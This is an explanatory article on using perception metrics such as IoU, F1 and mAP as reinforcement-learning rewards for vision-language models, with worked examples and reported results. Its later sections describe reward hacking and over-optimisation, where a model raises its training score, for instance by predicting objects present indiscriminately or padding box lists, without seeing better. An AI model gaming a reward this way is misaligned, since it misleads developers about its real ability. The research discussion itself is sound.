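# Perception metrics as reinforcement-learning rewards for vision-language models, and the risk of over-optimising them

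## Vision-language models, post-training and perception metrics

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. If asked where the dog is in a photograph, it can reply with four numbers that mark the edges of a box around the dog. Computer-vision researchers have long graded such replies with perception metrics, formulas that compare the predicted box with a reference box, usually drawn by a person. In early 2025 several groups began using these formulas as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains models to raise scores that were designed for testing them.

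### From an image to a box

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a small projector converts those vectors into the format the language model reads, and the language model writes the answer. Qwen2.5-VL, which Alibaba's Qwen Team described in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), is a useful example because several early experiments with perception rewards started from it.

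Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of two dogs, 1,120 pixels wide and 840 high, and asks where the left one is. The encoder divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 80 columns and 60 rows, or 4,800 patches, and computes a vector for each. Only nearby patches influence one another in 28 of the encoder's 32 layers, while all patches do in the other four. The projector then joins the vectors from each block of four adjacent patches and passes the result through a two-layer neural network. This produces 1,200 vectors, each as long as the vectors the language model uses for text.

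Language models read text as tokens (words, parts of words, single digits), each with its own vector, or embedding. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains, in a summary of the same architecture, that the image vectors enter the language model's context alongside the embeddings of the question. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and what it has written so far. For the left dog it might write [280, 200, 480, 400], meaning the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box in pixels. The model produces these coordinates only as text, and a program must convert the digits to numbers to obtain the box.

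Models use different conventions for box coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL uses actual pixels, while its successor, Qwen3-VL, scales every image to a grid from 0 to 1,000 (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), which puts the same dog at about [250, 238, 429, 476]. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rex-Omni, a detection model built on Qwen2.5-VL that reserves one special token for each value from 0 to 999. A box then takes four tokens, compared with 15 when the model spells out digits and separators.

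The projector is tiny compared with the vision encoder and language model it connects. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a projector of 50 million parameters to connect Kimi K2.6's vision encoder to GLM 5.2 and 5.3, two language models without vision, whose weights they left unchanged. Other designs omit the encoder and feed image patches almost directly to the language model. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that such models were less efficient on image data throughout the range they measured. They extrapolated that these models would catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth of what a recent flagship model uses, but would need considerably more training to do so on captioning, reading text and interpreting screenshots, which depend most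 on perception. The three-part design is still the usual one, and the results on perception rewards mostly concern it.

### Copying the reference, or scoring the answer

Pre-training on trillions of tokens of text and image data gives a VLM its general abilities. Post-training, which covers all later training, shapes how the model uses those abilities. The Qwen Team post-trained Qwen3-VL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then distillation from a stronger teacher model, then reinforcement learning on tasks that included locating objects, reading text and counting. Developers therefore use perception rewards to train general-purpose models as well as in research experiments.

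SFT is imitation. The developer supplies a reference answer $y$, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ the reference tokens before position $t$. Only the probability of the correct token enters the sum. How the model spreads the remaining probability over wrong tokens makes no difference.

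This is mostly harmless for prose but odd for coordinates. Suppose the right edge of the dog is at 480 and a model gives one of those three digits a probability of only 0.1. The loss on that digit is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$. It is the same whether the other 0.9 is on a last digit of 1, which would put the edge at 481, one pixel off, or on a first digit of 9, which would put it at 980, 500 pixels off. Special tokens do not help. *Hi-Token* (2026) points out that 323 and 350, which are close together in the image, are unrelated entries in such a vocabulary, and Jiang and colleagues observe that a model which predicts 32 where the reference has 33 is penalised as if it had missed completely.

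SFT can take distance into account if its loss is modified. *GemNav* (2026), on robot navigation, adds a squared-error term on the decoded coordinate, and *PanoGrounder* (2025), on finding objects in 3D scenes, adds a term that grows with the distance between the predicted digit and the correct one. The failure to account for distance therefore comes from cross-entropy rather than from imitation itself.

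Another weakness of SFT is harder to fix. During training, the model always continues from the reference's earlier tokens, never from its own, a practice known as teacher forcing. If the reference lists six boxes, the model practises writing six boxes, each after a correct predecessor, and never has to decide how many to write. Jiang and colleagues trace two familiar failures to teacher forcing. In use, the model either stops too soon and misses objects, or keeps repeating the same box with slightly shifted coordinates.

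In reinforcement learning, the model writes a complete answer, and a reward function scores it. The model in this role is called the policy, a distribution over possible answers. *Visual-RFT* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), one of the first projects to apply the method to perception, describes it as trial and error, in contrast to memorising correct answers. The reward can be any rule that a program can compute from the finished text. In the simplest case, the program extracts a box from the answer and measures how well it overlaps the reference box. *VLM-R1* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this reward for finding a single described object.

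The two methods are closer relatives than this makes them sound. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a text-only model for mathematics, writes both as one formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} w(o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is an answer of $|o|$ tokens, and $w$ is a weight. In SFT, the answers come from the reference data and every weight is 1. In reinforcement learning, the answers come from the model and the weight depends on the reward, so it can be negative.

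### Intersection over union, precision, recall and mAP

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|-|A\cap B|}.$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. In an example from *VerifIoU* (2024), a predicted box of area 6 and a reference box of area 9 overlap by an area of 1, so their IoU is 1/(6 + 9 − 1) = 1/14, or about 0.07.

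For the dog, IoU distinguishes the two errors that cross-entropy could not. The reference box measures 200 by 200 pixels, an area of 40,000. A prediction with its right edge at 481 covers 40,200 pixels, including the whole reference box, so its IoU is 0.995. With the right edge at 980, the prediction covers 140,000 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.29. But every box that misses the dog entirely scores 0, so IoU can't distinguish a box just beside the dog from one in the far corner of the picture.

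When an image holds many objects, a score must also account for the ones the model missed and the ones it made up. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley et al., 2020) describes the standard procedure, which matches each reference object to at most one prediction. The prediction must have the right category and exceed an IoU threshold, often 0.5. Matched predictions are true positives. All others are false positives, including a second box on an object that is already matched. Precision is the share of predictions that are true positives, and recall is the share of reference objects found. If a model writes five boxes for a picture of four dogs and three of the boxes are correct, its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67.

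Average precision (AP) also uses the confidence that a detector attaches to each box. It ranks all predictions for a category across the dataset, from most to least confident, and recomputes precision and recall after each one. Suppose the five boxes, in that order, are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1 until recall reaches 0.5, and 3/4 when the third dog is found and recall reaches 0.75. The fourth dog is never found, so recall stops there. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve after a smoothing step removes its dips, which here is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over categories. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, it also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

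Adding twenty more wrong boxes to the bottom of the ranked list leaves AP at 0.69, because recall no longer rises there. If one of the twenty instead matches the fourth dog, AP goes up. *Beyond mAP* (2022) showed that this kind of padding can inflate the score.

The metric is also awkward to use with VLMs, because they write boxes as text and often have no reliable confidence scores for ranking them. Jiang and colleagues note this problem and report precision, recall and F1 instead, while Liu and colleagues had the model write a confidence score beside each box. Other perception tasks have their own metrics, such as panoptic quality, which combines region overlap with correct detection, and caption metrics, which compare a generated description with a reference.

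### How GRPO turns scores into updates

A reward of 0.7 does not by itself tell the training algorithm whether to make an answer more likely. On an easy image 0.7 is poor, on a crowded one it may be excellent. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and most work on perception rewards has adopted, settles this by comparison. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers: 64 in the original experiments, eight in those of Shen and colleagues. A program scores them, and each answer receives an advantage,

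$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy proposes four boxes for the dog. Their mean IoU is 0.6 and their standard deviation (with the variance divided by four) is 0.224.

| Sampled box | IoU reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
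| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

Training makes answers A and B more likely and C and D less likely. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so if D has three edges right and one badly wrong, the update lowers the probability of all four, along with any reasoning the model wrote before them. The penalty concentrates on the bad edge only over many samples.

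Because of the division, the advantages don't reflect the absolute quality of the boxes. Four poor boxes with IoUs of 0.33, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27 get exactly the advantages in the table, though the best is barely better than the worst. Small differences in the score can therefore produce full-sized updates, even when they come only from a sloppily drawn reference box. When all rewards in a group are equal, as when four boxes all miss the dog, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that the group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. The Qwen Team trained Qwen3-VL with a different algorithm, SAPO, but its choice of questions fits the same logic. It discarded questions on which all 16 sampled answers failed and those a model already solved more than 90% of the time.

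The full objective adds two restraints:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\,D_{i,t}\Big)\right].$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability the current policy gives to a token, divided by the probability it had when the policy sampled the answer. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases in the probability of a token in box A once it has grown by 20%, and stops rewarding decreases in the probability of a token in box D once it has shrunk by 20%. The clip limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy, which matters when the algorithm reuses a batch for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* used each batch for a single update, so the ratio was still 1 and the clip had no effect.

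The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, acts over the whole run. It compares the policy with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a copy from just before reinforcement learning began, through the estimate

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

which is zero where the two models give a token the same probability and positive everywhere else. A token whose probability has doubled costs 0.19, one whose probability has halved costs 0.31, each multiplied by the weight $\beta$. That weight is small in practice. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and Jiang and colleagues 0.01, while Shen and colleagues used 0.04 for single boxes and 0 for detecting many objects, which removes the tether altogether. The looser it is, the further the policy can travel towards whatever the reward favours.

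### A higher score and better sight

Jiang and colleagues measured their model on COCO before and after reinforcement learning. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, its F1 score rose from 68.2 to 72.0, mostly because precision rose from 70.1 to 76.3, while recall rose only from 66.4 to 68.1. At the strict threshold of 0.95, where a box must fit almost perfectly, F1 barely changed, from 15.8 to 15.9. That threshold is hard to meet (the best specialised detector in the comparison reached 25.4), but the pattern suggests that the model mainly learned to stop producing superfluous boxes and hardly improved at placing them accurately. This is a real improvement for users, but it is less clear whether the model's vision improved.

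*DeepSeekMath* had earlier hinted at something similar in a text-only model. Reinforcement learning made the majority vote among several sampled answers correct more often, but did not increase the share of problems on which at least one sample was correct. The training seemed to make correct answers more likely when the model could already produce them. A VLM whose average IoU rises may likewise be choosing more reliably among boxes it could already produce before training.

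Applications also differ in what they need from a score. Bolya and colleagues warned in 2020 that optimising for mAP alone could hide which errors matter. In tumour detection, noticing the tumour is essential, but a doctor can correct its outline, whereas a robot's grip may fail if the bounding box is slightly misplaced. Their warning concerned people choosing between detectors, but reinforcement learning optimises the metric automatically over thousands of updates. It can also end in reward hacking, where the policy raises the score through behaviour that does not achieve what the reward was meant to measure. A higher score may therefore not mean that the model sees better.

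## Turning a detection or segmentation score into a reward

Researchers used test metrics as rewards for vision models well before GRPO reached VLMs. They had trained captioning models this way since at least 2015, and *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to detection and segmentation. Its models were not VLMs. The detector, for example, took an image but no question and output a list of boxes, each written as six tokens (four coordinates, a category and a confidence score). Researchers later applied the method to VLMs almost unchanged and faced the same main difficulty.

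### Imitate first, then maximise the metric

The recipe has two stages. The model first learns to imitate reference annotations, as in SFT. An algorithm called REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, then raises the expected reward of the model's own outputs by following the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}[R(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

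where $x$ is the image, $y$ an output sampled from the model and $R$ the reward. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies the gradient, so it does not have to be differentiable. This matters for perception metrics, which match boxes to objects and apply thresholds, and can therefore jump when a box moves by a pixel.

Some images are harder than others, so Pinto and colleagues sampled a second output $y'$ for the same image and used $R(x,y)-R(x,y')$ as the weight. If the first output scores 0.7 and the second 0.5, training makes the first more likely, with a weight of 0.2. GRPO uses the same principle, but with a group of outputs instead of a single second output.

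Imitation has to come first because a model with random weights would almost never write a box that matches an object, so nearly all rewards would be equal. Starting from a trained imitator also seems to have kept the second stage stable, even though the experiments used no KL penalty or similar restraint.

### From a dataset score to a score for one image

REINFORCE needs a reward for each output, but mAP is defined only over a whole dataset. It ranks the predicted boxes from all images by confidence, so a box's effect on the score depends on the boxes in the other images.

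Panoptic quality (PQ) has the same problem. It grades panoptic segmentation, in which a model assigns the pixels of an image to categories and to individual objects. For each category $k$ in the set $K$, a program matches predicted segments with reference segments and computes

$$\mathrm{PQ} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\sum_{(p,g)\in TP_k}\mathrm{IoU}(p,g)}{|TP_k|+\tfrac12|FP_k|+\tfrac12|FN_k|},$$

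where $TP_k$ contains the matched pairs, $FP_k$ the predicted segments without a partner and $FN_k$ the reference segments that the model missed. Suppose a dataset has two images. One shows a single dog, which the model segments with an IoU of 0.8. The other shows four dogs, of which the model finds one, also at 0.8. Taken separately, the images score 0.8 and 0.8/2.5 = 0.32, an average of 0.56. The PQ of the dataset is 1.6/3.5, or 0.46. Training on the per-image average would optimise a different number.

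Pinto and colleagues replaced each metric with a simpler score that a program can compute for one image. For panoptic segmentation they used

$$R = \sum_{(p,g)\in TP}\mathrm{IoU}(p,g) - 0.3\,|FP|.$$

Missing an object carries no penalty beyond the lost IoU. The weight of 0.3 sets the probability of being correct above which the model should add a segment. If a correct segment would earn 0.8, adding it raises the expected reward when its chance of being correct exceeds 27%.

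For detection, the reward was the number of reference boxes the model found, minus 0.3 for each duplicate (an extra box on an object already matched). If a model writes five boxes for four dogs, with three correct and two duplicates, it gets 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the two extra boxes are on empty grass instead, it gets 3, because the reward doesn't penalise boxes on the background. AP doesn't penalise them either if they rank low enough in confidence.

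To train for mAP, the researchers averaged this reward over several IoU ranges and weighted the categories by their frequency. They trained the confidence score separately, with a supervised loss that made it predict the IoU of each sampled box. All three rewards produced clear gains on COCO:

| Metric | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Panoptic quality | 43.1 | 46.1 |
| Average recall, up to 100 boxes | 54.4 | 68.4 |
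| mAP | 39.2 | 54.3 |

Pix2Seq, an earlier detector that also outputs boxes as tokens, reached an mAP of 47.1 with an encoder of the same size, using several hand-designed tricks such as adding fake boxes to the training data.

Because the reward was only a substitute for the metric, Pinto and colleagues checked whether the two rose together. On validation images they saw no significant divergence for either detection or panoptic segmentation, and mAP was still rising slowly after 60,000 steps. They warned that this is not guaranteed for other rewards, and that a model may exploit weaknesses in how a reward is defined. They tested only whether the metric rose with the reward, and left to further validation whether a higher metric means a more useful model.

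Another of their experiments used a reward that involves no reference image. To make a model colour black-and-white photographs more vividly, they multiplied the share of vivid pixels by a measure of hue variety, so a blue lemon would score as well as a yellow one. After 1,000 steps, the vivid share had risen from 0.46 to 0.97, and the results look more colourful, as intended.

### IoU rewards for vision-language models

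In 2025 several groups applied the recipe to VLMs, with GRPO in place of REINFORCE. The detection reward that Liu and colleagues designed for Visual-RFT has three parts, $R = R_{\mathrm{IoU}} + R_{\mathrm{conf}} + R_{\mathrm{format}}$. The last checks that the model puts its reasoning and its answer between the right tags. For the other two, a program sorts the $n$ predicted boxes by confidence, matches them with reference boxes and sets the IoU of a box to 0 if it has no partner or falls below a threshold. Then

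$$R_{\mathrm{IoU}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IoU}_i,\qquad R_{\mathrm{conf}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i,\qquad r_i=\begin{cases}c_i & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}_i\neq 0\\ 1-c_i & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}_i=0,\end{cases}$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence the model wrote beside box $i$. If one box has an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, and another misses with a confidence of 0.3, the IoU term is 0.4 and the confidence term 0.8.

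Both terms are averages over the boxes the model wrote, so they don't penalise missed objects. In a photograph of ten dogs, one perfect box with full confidence gets the same reward as ten. Under the confidence term, a box with a 60% chance of matching has an expected reward of $0.6c + 0.4(1-c) = 0.4 + 0.2c$, which is highest at $c = 1$. A policy that maximises this term would therefore report full confidence for every box that is more likely right than wrong, leaving little difference in confidence for AP to rank boxes by. The supervised loss of Pinto and colleagues avoids this because it trains the confidence score towards the expected IoU.

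The reward nevertheless worked well in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on eight COCO categories for 200 steps. With one training image per category, SFT left mAP almost unchanged, at 19.5 compared with 19.6 before training, while reinforcement learning raised it to 33.6. With 16 images per category, mAP reached 31.3 with SFT and 46.8 with reinforcement learning. In another test, they trained the model on 65 categories and evaluated it on 15 others. Its mAP rose from 9.8 to 13.6 with SFT and to 31.3 with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning was smaller for the 7B model, whose mAP went from 26.3 to 25.7 with SFT and to 35.8 with reinforcement learning.

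The training probably helped the model apply what it already knew to writing bounding boxes, since eight photographs seem too few to teach it what a train or a toilet looks like. The larger model was better at writing boxes from the start, so it probably had less to gain.

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, paid more attention to how boxes and objects are paired. A VLM may list dogs from right to left while the reference lists them from left to right, and a program that compares the lists item by item would then give every box a poor score. Yu and colleagues instead looked for the pairing $\hat\sigma$ with the highest total reward, using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems:

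$$\hat\sigma=\arg\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\big(y_i,z_{\sigma(i)}\big),\qquad S_{\mathrm{answer}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Phi\big(y_i,z_{\hat\sigma(i)}\big).$$

Here $y_i$ is a prediction, $z_j$ a reference annotation and $\Phi$ a measure of how well they agree, such as IoU for boxes or a score based on distance for points. A format reward adds 1 for a well-formed answer and subtracts 1 otherwise. For detection, they combined IoU with a reward for the right category, an F1 term and a penalty for missed objects. Adding these one at a time, in a smaller experiment with 10,000 images, gave the following AP on COCO:

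| Reward | AP |
|---|---|
| Format and IoU | 18.8 |
| With category | 20.2 |
| With category and F1 | 27.6 |
| With category, F1 and missed-object penalty | 28.1 |

The F1 term made by far the largest difference. Because F1 includes recall, this would be expected if averaging over the boxes the policy outputs does little to reward it for finding more objects.

In the full experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 16.1 to 31.9 AP, compared with 25.9 for SFT alone. When Yu and colleagues compared the lists in order instead of matching them with the Hungarian algorithm, the model reached only 23.5 AP. The full version beat YOLOv3 (27.9) but not Faster R-CNN (35.6) or DETR (42.0), and all three are old designs, so the description of the model as matching or exceeding specialised detectors is generous.

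Reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT depended heavily on the task. It was about one percentage point for finding a single described object. In counting, where the model marks each object with a point and then adds up the points, reinforcement learning reached 78.1% and SFT 58.0%. The larger gap in counting fits the weakness of teacher forcing, under which a model never practises deciding how many items to write.

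Yu and colleagues also tested whether the model should reason in words before it answers. Liu and colleagues had required this and credited it with part of their gains. In Perception-R1, written reasoning lowered accuracy on RefCOCO, a benchmark for finding described objects, from 89.1% to 75.1%, and lowered detection from 28.1 to 25.7 AP.

### One training run for boxes and equations

These experiments trained a separate model for each kind of task. *One RL to See Them All* (2025) presents V-Triune, a system from the Chinese company MiniMax that instead trains one model on mathematics, puzzles, science questions and charts, together with detection, grounding (finding a described object), counting and reading text. These tasks need different rewards, so each training example specifies which program should grade the answer, with what parameters, and how much accuracy and format should count.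 A separate server runs the two graders. One checks whether a final answer is correct, for counting and text reading as well as mathematics, and the other scores boxes. Developers can add a task by adding a grader, without changing the training loop.

The system also logs rewards, answer lengths and IoU separately for each data source, which helps show how written reasoning differs between tasks. In one run with a 32B model, words such as "re-check" became more common in answers to mathematics problems and puzzles but stayed almost absent from detection answers, which settled at around 325 tokens.

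For boxes, the reward equals the IoU if it reaches a threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The MiniMax team found that mAP performed similarly as a reward, but preferred IoU because it was easier to interpret and control. Shen and colleagues used AP and had trouble with superfluous boxes. A threshold of 0.5, common in earlier work, was too lenient. Many different misplacements of a box earn the same high reward, and performance on single-object images declined late in training. A threshold of 0.99 removed the ambiguity but created a cold start, because almost every answer scored 0 at first.

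Their solution was to tighten the threshold in stages: 0.85 for the first 10% of training, 0.95 until 25%, and 0.99 for the rest. If a dog fills a box of 200 by 200 pixels, one edge of the predicted box can be too far out by up to 35 pixels in the first stage, 10 in the second and 2 in the last. For an object 20 pixels wide, a one-pixel error fails the final threshold. Few human annotators draw boxes that precisely, so in the last stage the reward for small objects must depend partly on chance.

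The team trained on 47,700 examples, of which 20,600 were perception tasks, and kept the vision encoder frozen because training it made detection collapse. Their 7B model, Orsta, improved on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 59.6 to 63.4 mAP on COCO images with several objects and from 35.0 to 42.8 on images with one. These figures are not comparable with the standard COCO scores above. The models output no confidence scores, so the team computed mAP for each image and averaged the results, using the same per-image substitute in the evaluation as in the reward.

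The largest gain in the paper is the least informative about vision. An early release of Qwen2.5-VL-32B had known faults in perception and output formatting, and scored 1.6 on images with several objects. Training raised its score to 50.3. The corrected release scored 62.8 before this training and 64.3 after it. Most of the early release's gain therefore came from repairing faults that the developers could fix by other means.

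### Counting misses and false alarms in crowded scenes

By 2026 the most detailed study of a detection reward concerned images with hundreds of objects. Chaybouti, Dahou and colleagues (2026), in *Falcon Perception-HD*, started from a compact model of 0.6 billion parameters that writes a centre, a box size and a mask for each object. They matched boxes with the Hungarian algorithm at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and used the reward

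$$R = -(FN + 0.3\,FP),$$

where $FN$ is the number of missed objects and $FP$ the number of predictions without a partner. If a scene holds 300 objects and the model finds 200 of them while adding 50 false boxes, the reward is −115. In contrast to the recall reward of Pinto and colleagues, boxes on the background now cost as much as duplicates. A guess pays off if its chance of being correct exceeds 0.3/1.3, or 23%, so the reward still favours finding more objects over avoiding errors. The researchers chose this deliberately, because the model tended to stop too early.

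F1 rose from 72.3 to 80.5 on the crowded images of PBench, a benchmark introduced with the original Falcon Perception model. The gain was between 0.6 and 2.5 points in scenes with fewer than 100 objects and more than 21 points in scenes with over 300. Much larger general-purpose VLMs fail almost completely on crowded images. The 30B version of Qwen3-VL scored 8.9 on them, although it is ahead on ordinary images in four of five difficulty levels. Rex-Omni, a specialist detector by Jiang and colleagues, scored 37.4 on the crowded PBench images against 73.9 for Falcon Perception-HD when both were graded on boxes, but they scored about the same on Dense200, an outside benchmark, at 78.4 and 78.1.

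Chaybouti and colleagues ran a control that most other projects lack: SFT on exactly the same new data.

| Model | F1, crowded images | F1 without duplicate filters | Share of duplicate masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 71.9 | 64.9 | 35.1% |
| After SFT | 77.3 | 62.5 | 46.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.5 | 78.8 | 3.2% |

Detectors often rely on filters that delete overlapping predictions after the model has finished. With these filters on, SFT achieved more than half of the improvement, so the data accounted for much of it. With the filters off, SFT made the model slightly worse because the model produced more duplicates. The last column shows the share of masks that duplicated another when the filter on object centres was off. Only reinforcement learning removed the repetition, because each duplicate counted as a false positive, so answers with many duplicates scored below the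 others in their group.

The researchers found the same result with a simple 70-million-parameter detector modelled on Pix2Seq. After imitation training, the detector had not learned to end its list, and its F1 on COCO was 14.3, or 25.2 with duplicates filtered out. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, its F1 rose to 59.6, and filtering added only 0.2.

These large improvements seem to draw on abilities the model already had. Before reinforcement learning, the best of eight sampled answers per crowded image scored 79.0, close to the 80.5 that the trained model later achieved with one. The way the researchers selected data also suggests this. For difficult descriptions, they kept only cases in which GPT-5 judged the model's default answer wrong and at least one of eight samples right. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning cannot teach the model to read text that it never learned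 to see. On questions that require reading, the model gained two points and remained about 20 behind the 30B Qwen3-VL.

In the same project, choosing a model by F1 alone would have meant choosing the one that was worse at judging whether an object was present. Before listing any objects, Falcon Perception predicts whether the requested object is in the image. Every image used for reinforcement learning contained the object, so training never rewarded a prediction that it was absent. In a first version, the model came to predict "present" almost indiscriminately. On SACO, a benchmark that includes requests for absent objects, average F1 rose from 67.0 to 73.3, but the correlation between these predictions and the truth fell from 59.6 to 38.8, where 100 is perfect. Excluding the predictions from the updates solved the problem, raising the correlation to 62.2, though F1 rose only to 68.7.

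Even a sound reward can have unintended effects because of the algorithm that applies it. GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so if two answers have the same advantage, each token in the shorter one receives a larger update. When a complete answer is ten times as long as one that gives up early, this discourages complete answers. Chaybouti and colleagues divided by a constant instead of the answer's length. On scenes with more than 300 objects, F1 was 69.8 with the constant and 61.2 with the standard average, but the standard average was up to four points better on less crowded scenes.

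### Partial credit and cut-offs

The rewards described so far differ in how much credit they give to an imperfect box. A continuous reward increases with every improvement in overlap, while a threshold reward increases only when the overlap crosses the threshold. GRPO compares rewards within a group, so the difference is easiest to see in the four boxes from the earlier example, with IoUs of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

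| Reward for each box | Advantage of A (0.9) | B (0.7) | C (0.5) | D (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| IoU if at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | +1.12 | +0.52 | −0.07 | −1.57 |
| 1 if IoU is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| IoU if at least 0.85, otherwise 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| IoU if at least 0.99, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

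With plain IoU as the reward, the policy learns to prefer every better box to every worse one. With a pass threshold of 0.5, it learns to find the object but not to fit the box more tightly. At 0.85, it learns to imitate its single best attempt, and a box that nearly passes earns no more than a complete miss. At 0.99, no box passes, so the policy learns nothing from this group.

Direct comparisons of thresholds are rare. In *Visual-RFT++* (2026), Liu and colleagues kept the detection reward from their earlier work and varied its threshold. With eight training images per category, mAP was 45.1 at a threshold of 0.3, 47.4 at 0.5 and 43.6 at 0.7. They explain that the low threshold lets poor matches through, while the high one leaves too few positive examples. These results do not necessarily conflict with V-Triune, which ends at 0.99, because the MiniMax team used larger models, raised the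 threshold gradually, and selected examples on which a 7B model had partial success in 16 attempts. The best threshold seems to depend on how good the policy's samples already are, which is a reason to change it during training.

Liu and colleagues also compared partial credit with all-or-nothing rewards for text answers. On tasks that required searching the web, they rewarded one version of the model only for exactly matching the reference answer, and another according to an F1 score for word overlap between its answer and the reference. Over three training runs, the version with partial credit matched the reference exactly 55.3% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the version trained on exact matches.

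The evidence is mixed on whether a continuous reward makes box placement more precise. Yu and colleagues rewarded plain IoU for single objects, and on RefCOCO the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.95 rose from 33.0% to 35.0%, about as much as the share above 0.5. Chaybouti and colleagues tried the panoptic reward of Pinto and colleagues, which gives more credit for tighter masks, and found no benefit over simple counting. The average overlap of matched masks was 67.7 with the panoptic reward, 68.0 with counting and 67.4 before training. However, a reward can only select among differences that appear in the samples, and their samples hardly differed in the sizes and outlines that a continuous reward could have improved. During training, the model sampled different object centres but always took its most probable box size, and the part that draws the masks was frozen.

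## How reward can rise while performance falls

Pinto and colleagues found that their metrics rose with their rewards, but warned that other rewards might diverge from what they are meant to measure. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces it to his remark that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." IoU or F1 may therefore describe a model less well once that metric is used as a training reward.

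### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward (the score used in training) by cheating. Over-optimisation means training past the point where true performance stops improving or falls. The two often occur together, but a policy may also cheat on a tenth of its questions and improve enough on the rest that its true performance still rises on average.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training that makes outputs that score well on the proxy more likely and degrades the true objective. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) more specifically requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and that the trained policy earn less true reward than the base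 policy.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never related to good performance. Rewarding a detector for placing boxes as far as possible from the target object would ruin it, but nobody would call the result hacking. The comparison with the base policy requires performance to fall overall, not just in one respect. In the first version of Falcon Perception-HD, F1 rose while the model became worse at judging whether an object was present. Under this definition, that counts as hacking only if absent objects matter enough for the loss to outweigh the gain.

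### Four ways for a metric to mislead

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. The mildest is regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. If a reference box is a little too wide, the predicted box that happens to be too wide in the same way gets the highest IoU. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the size of the effect when true quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The share of a high score that reflects real quality is then

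$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

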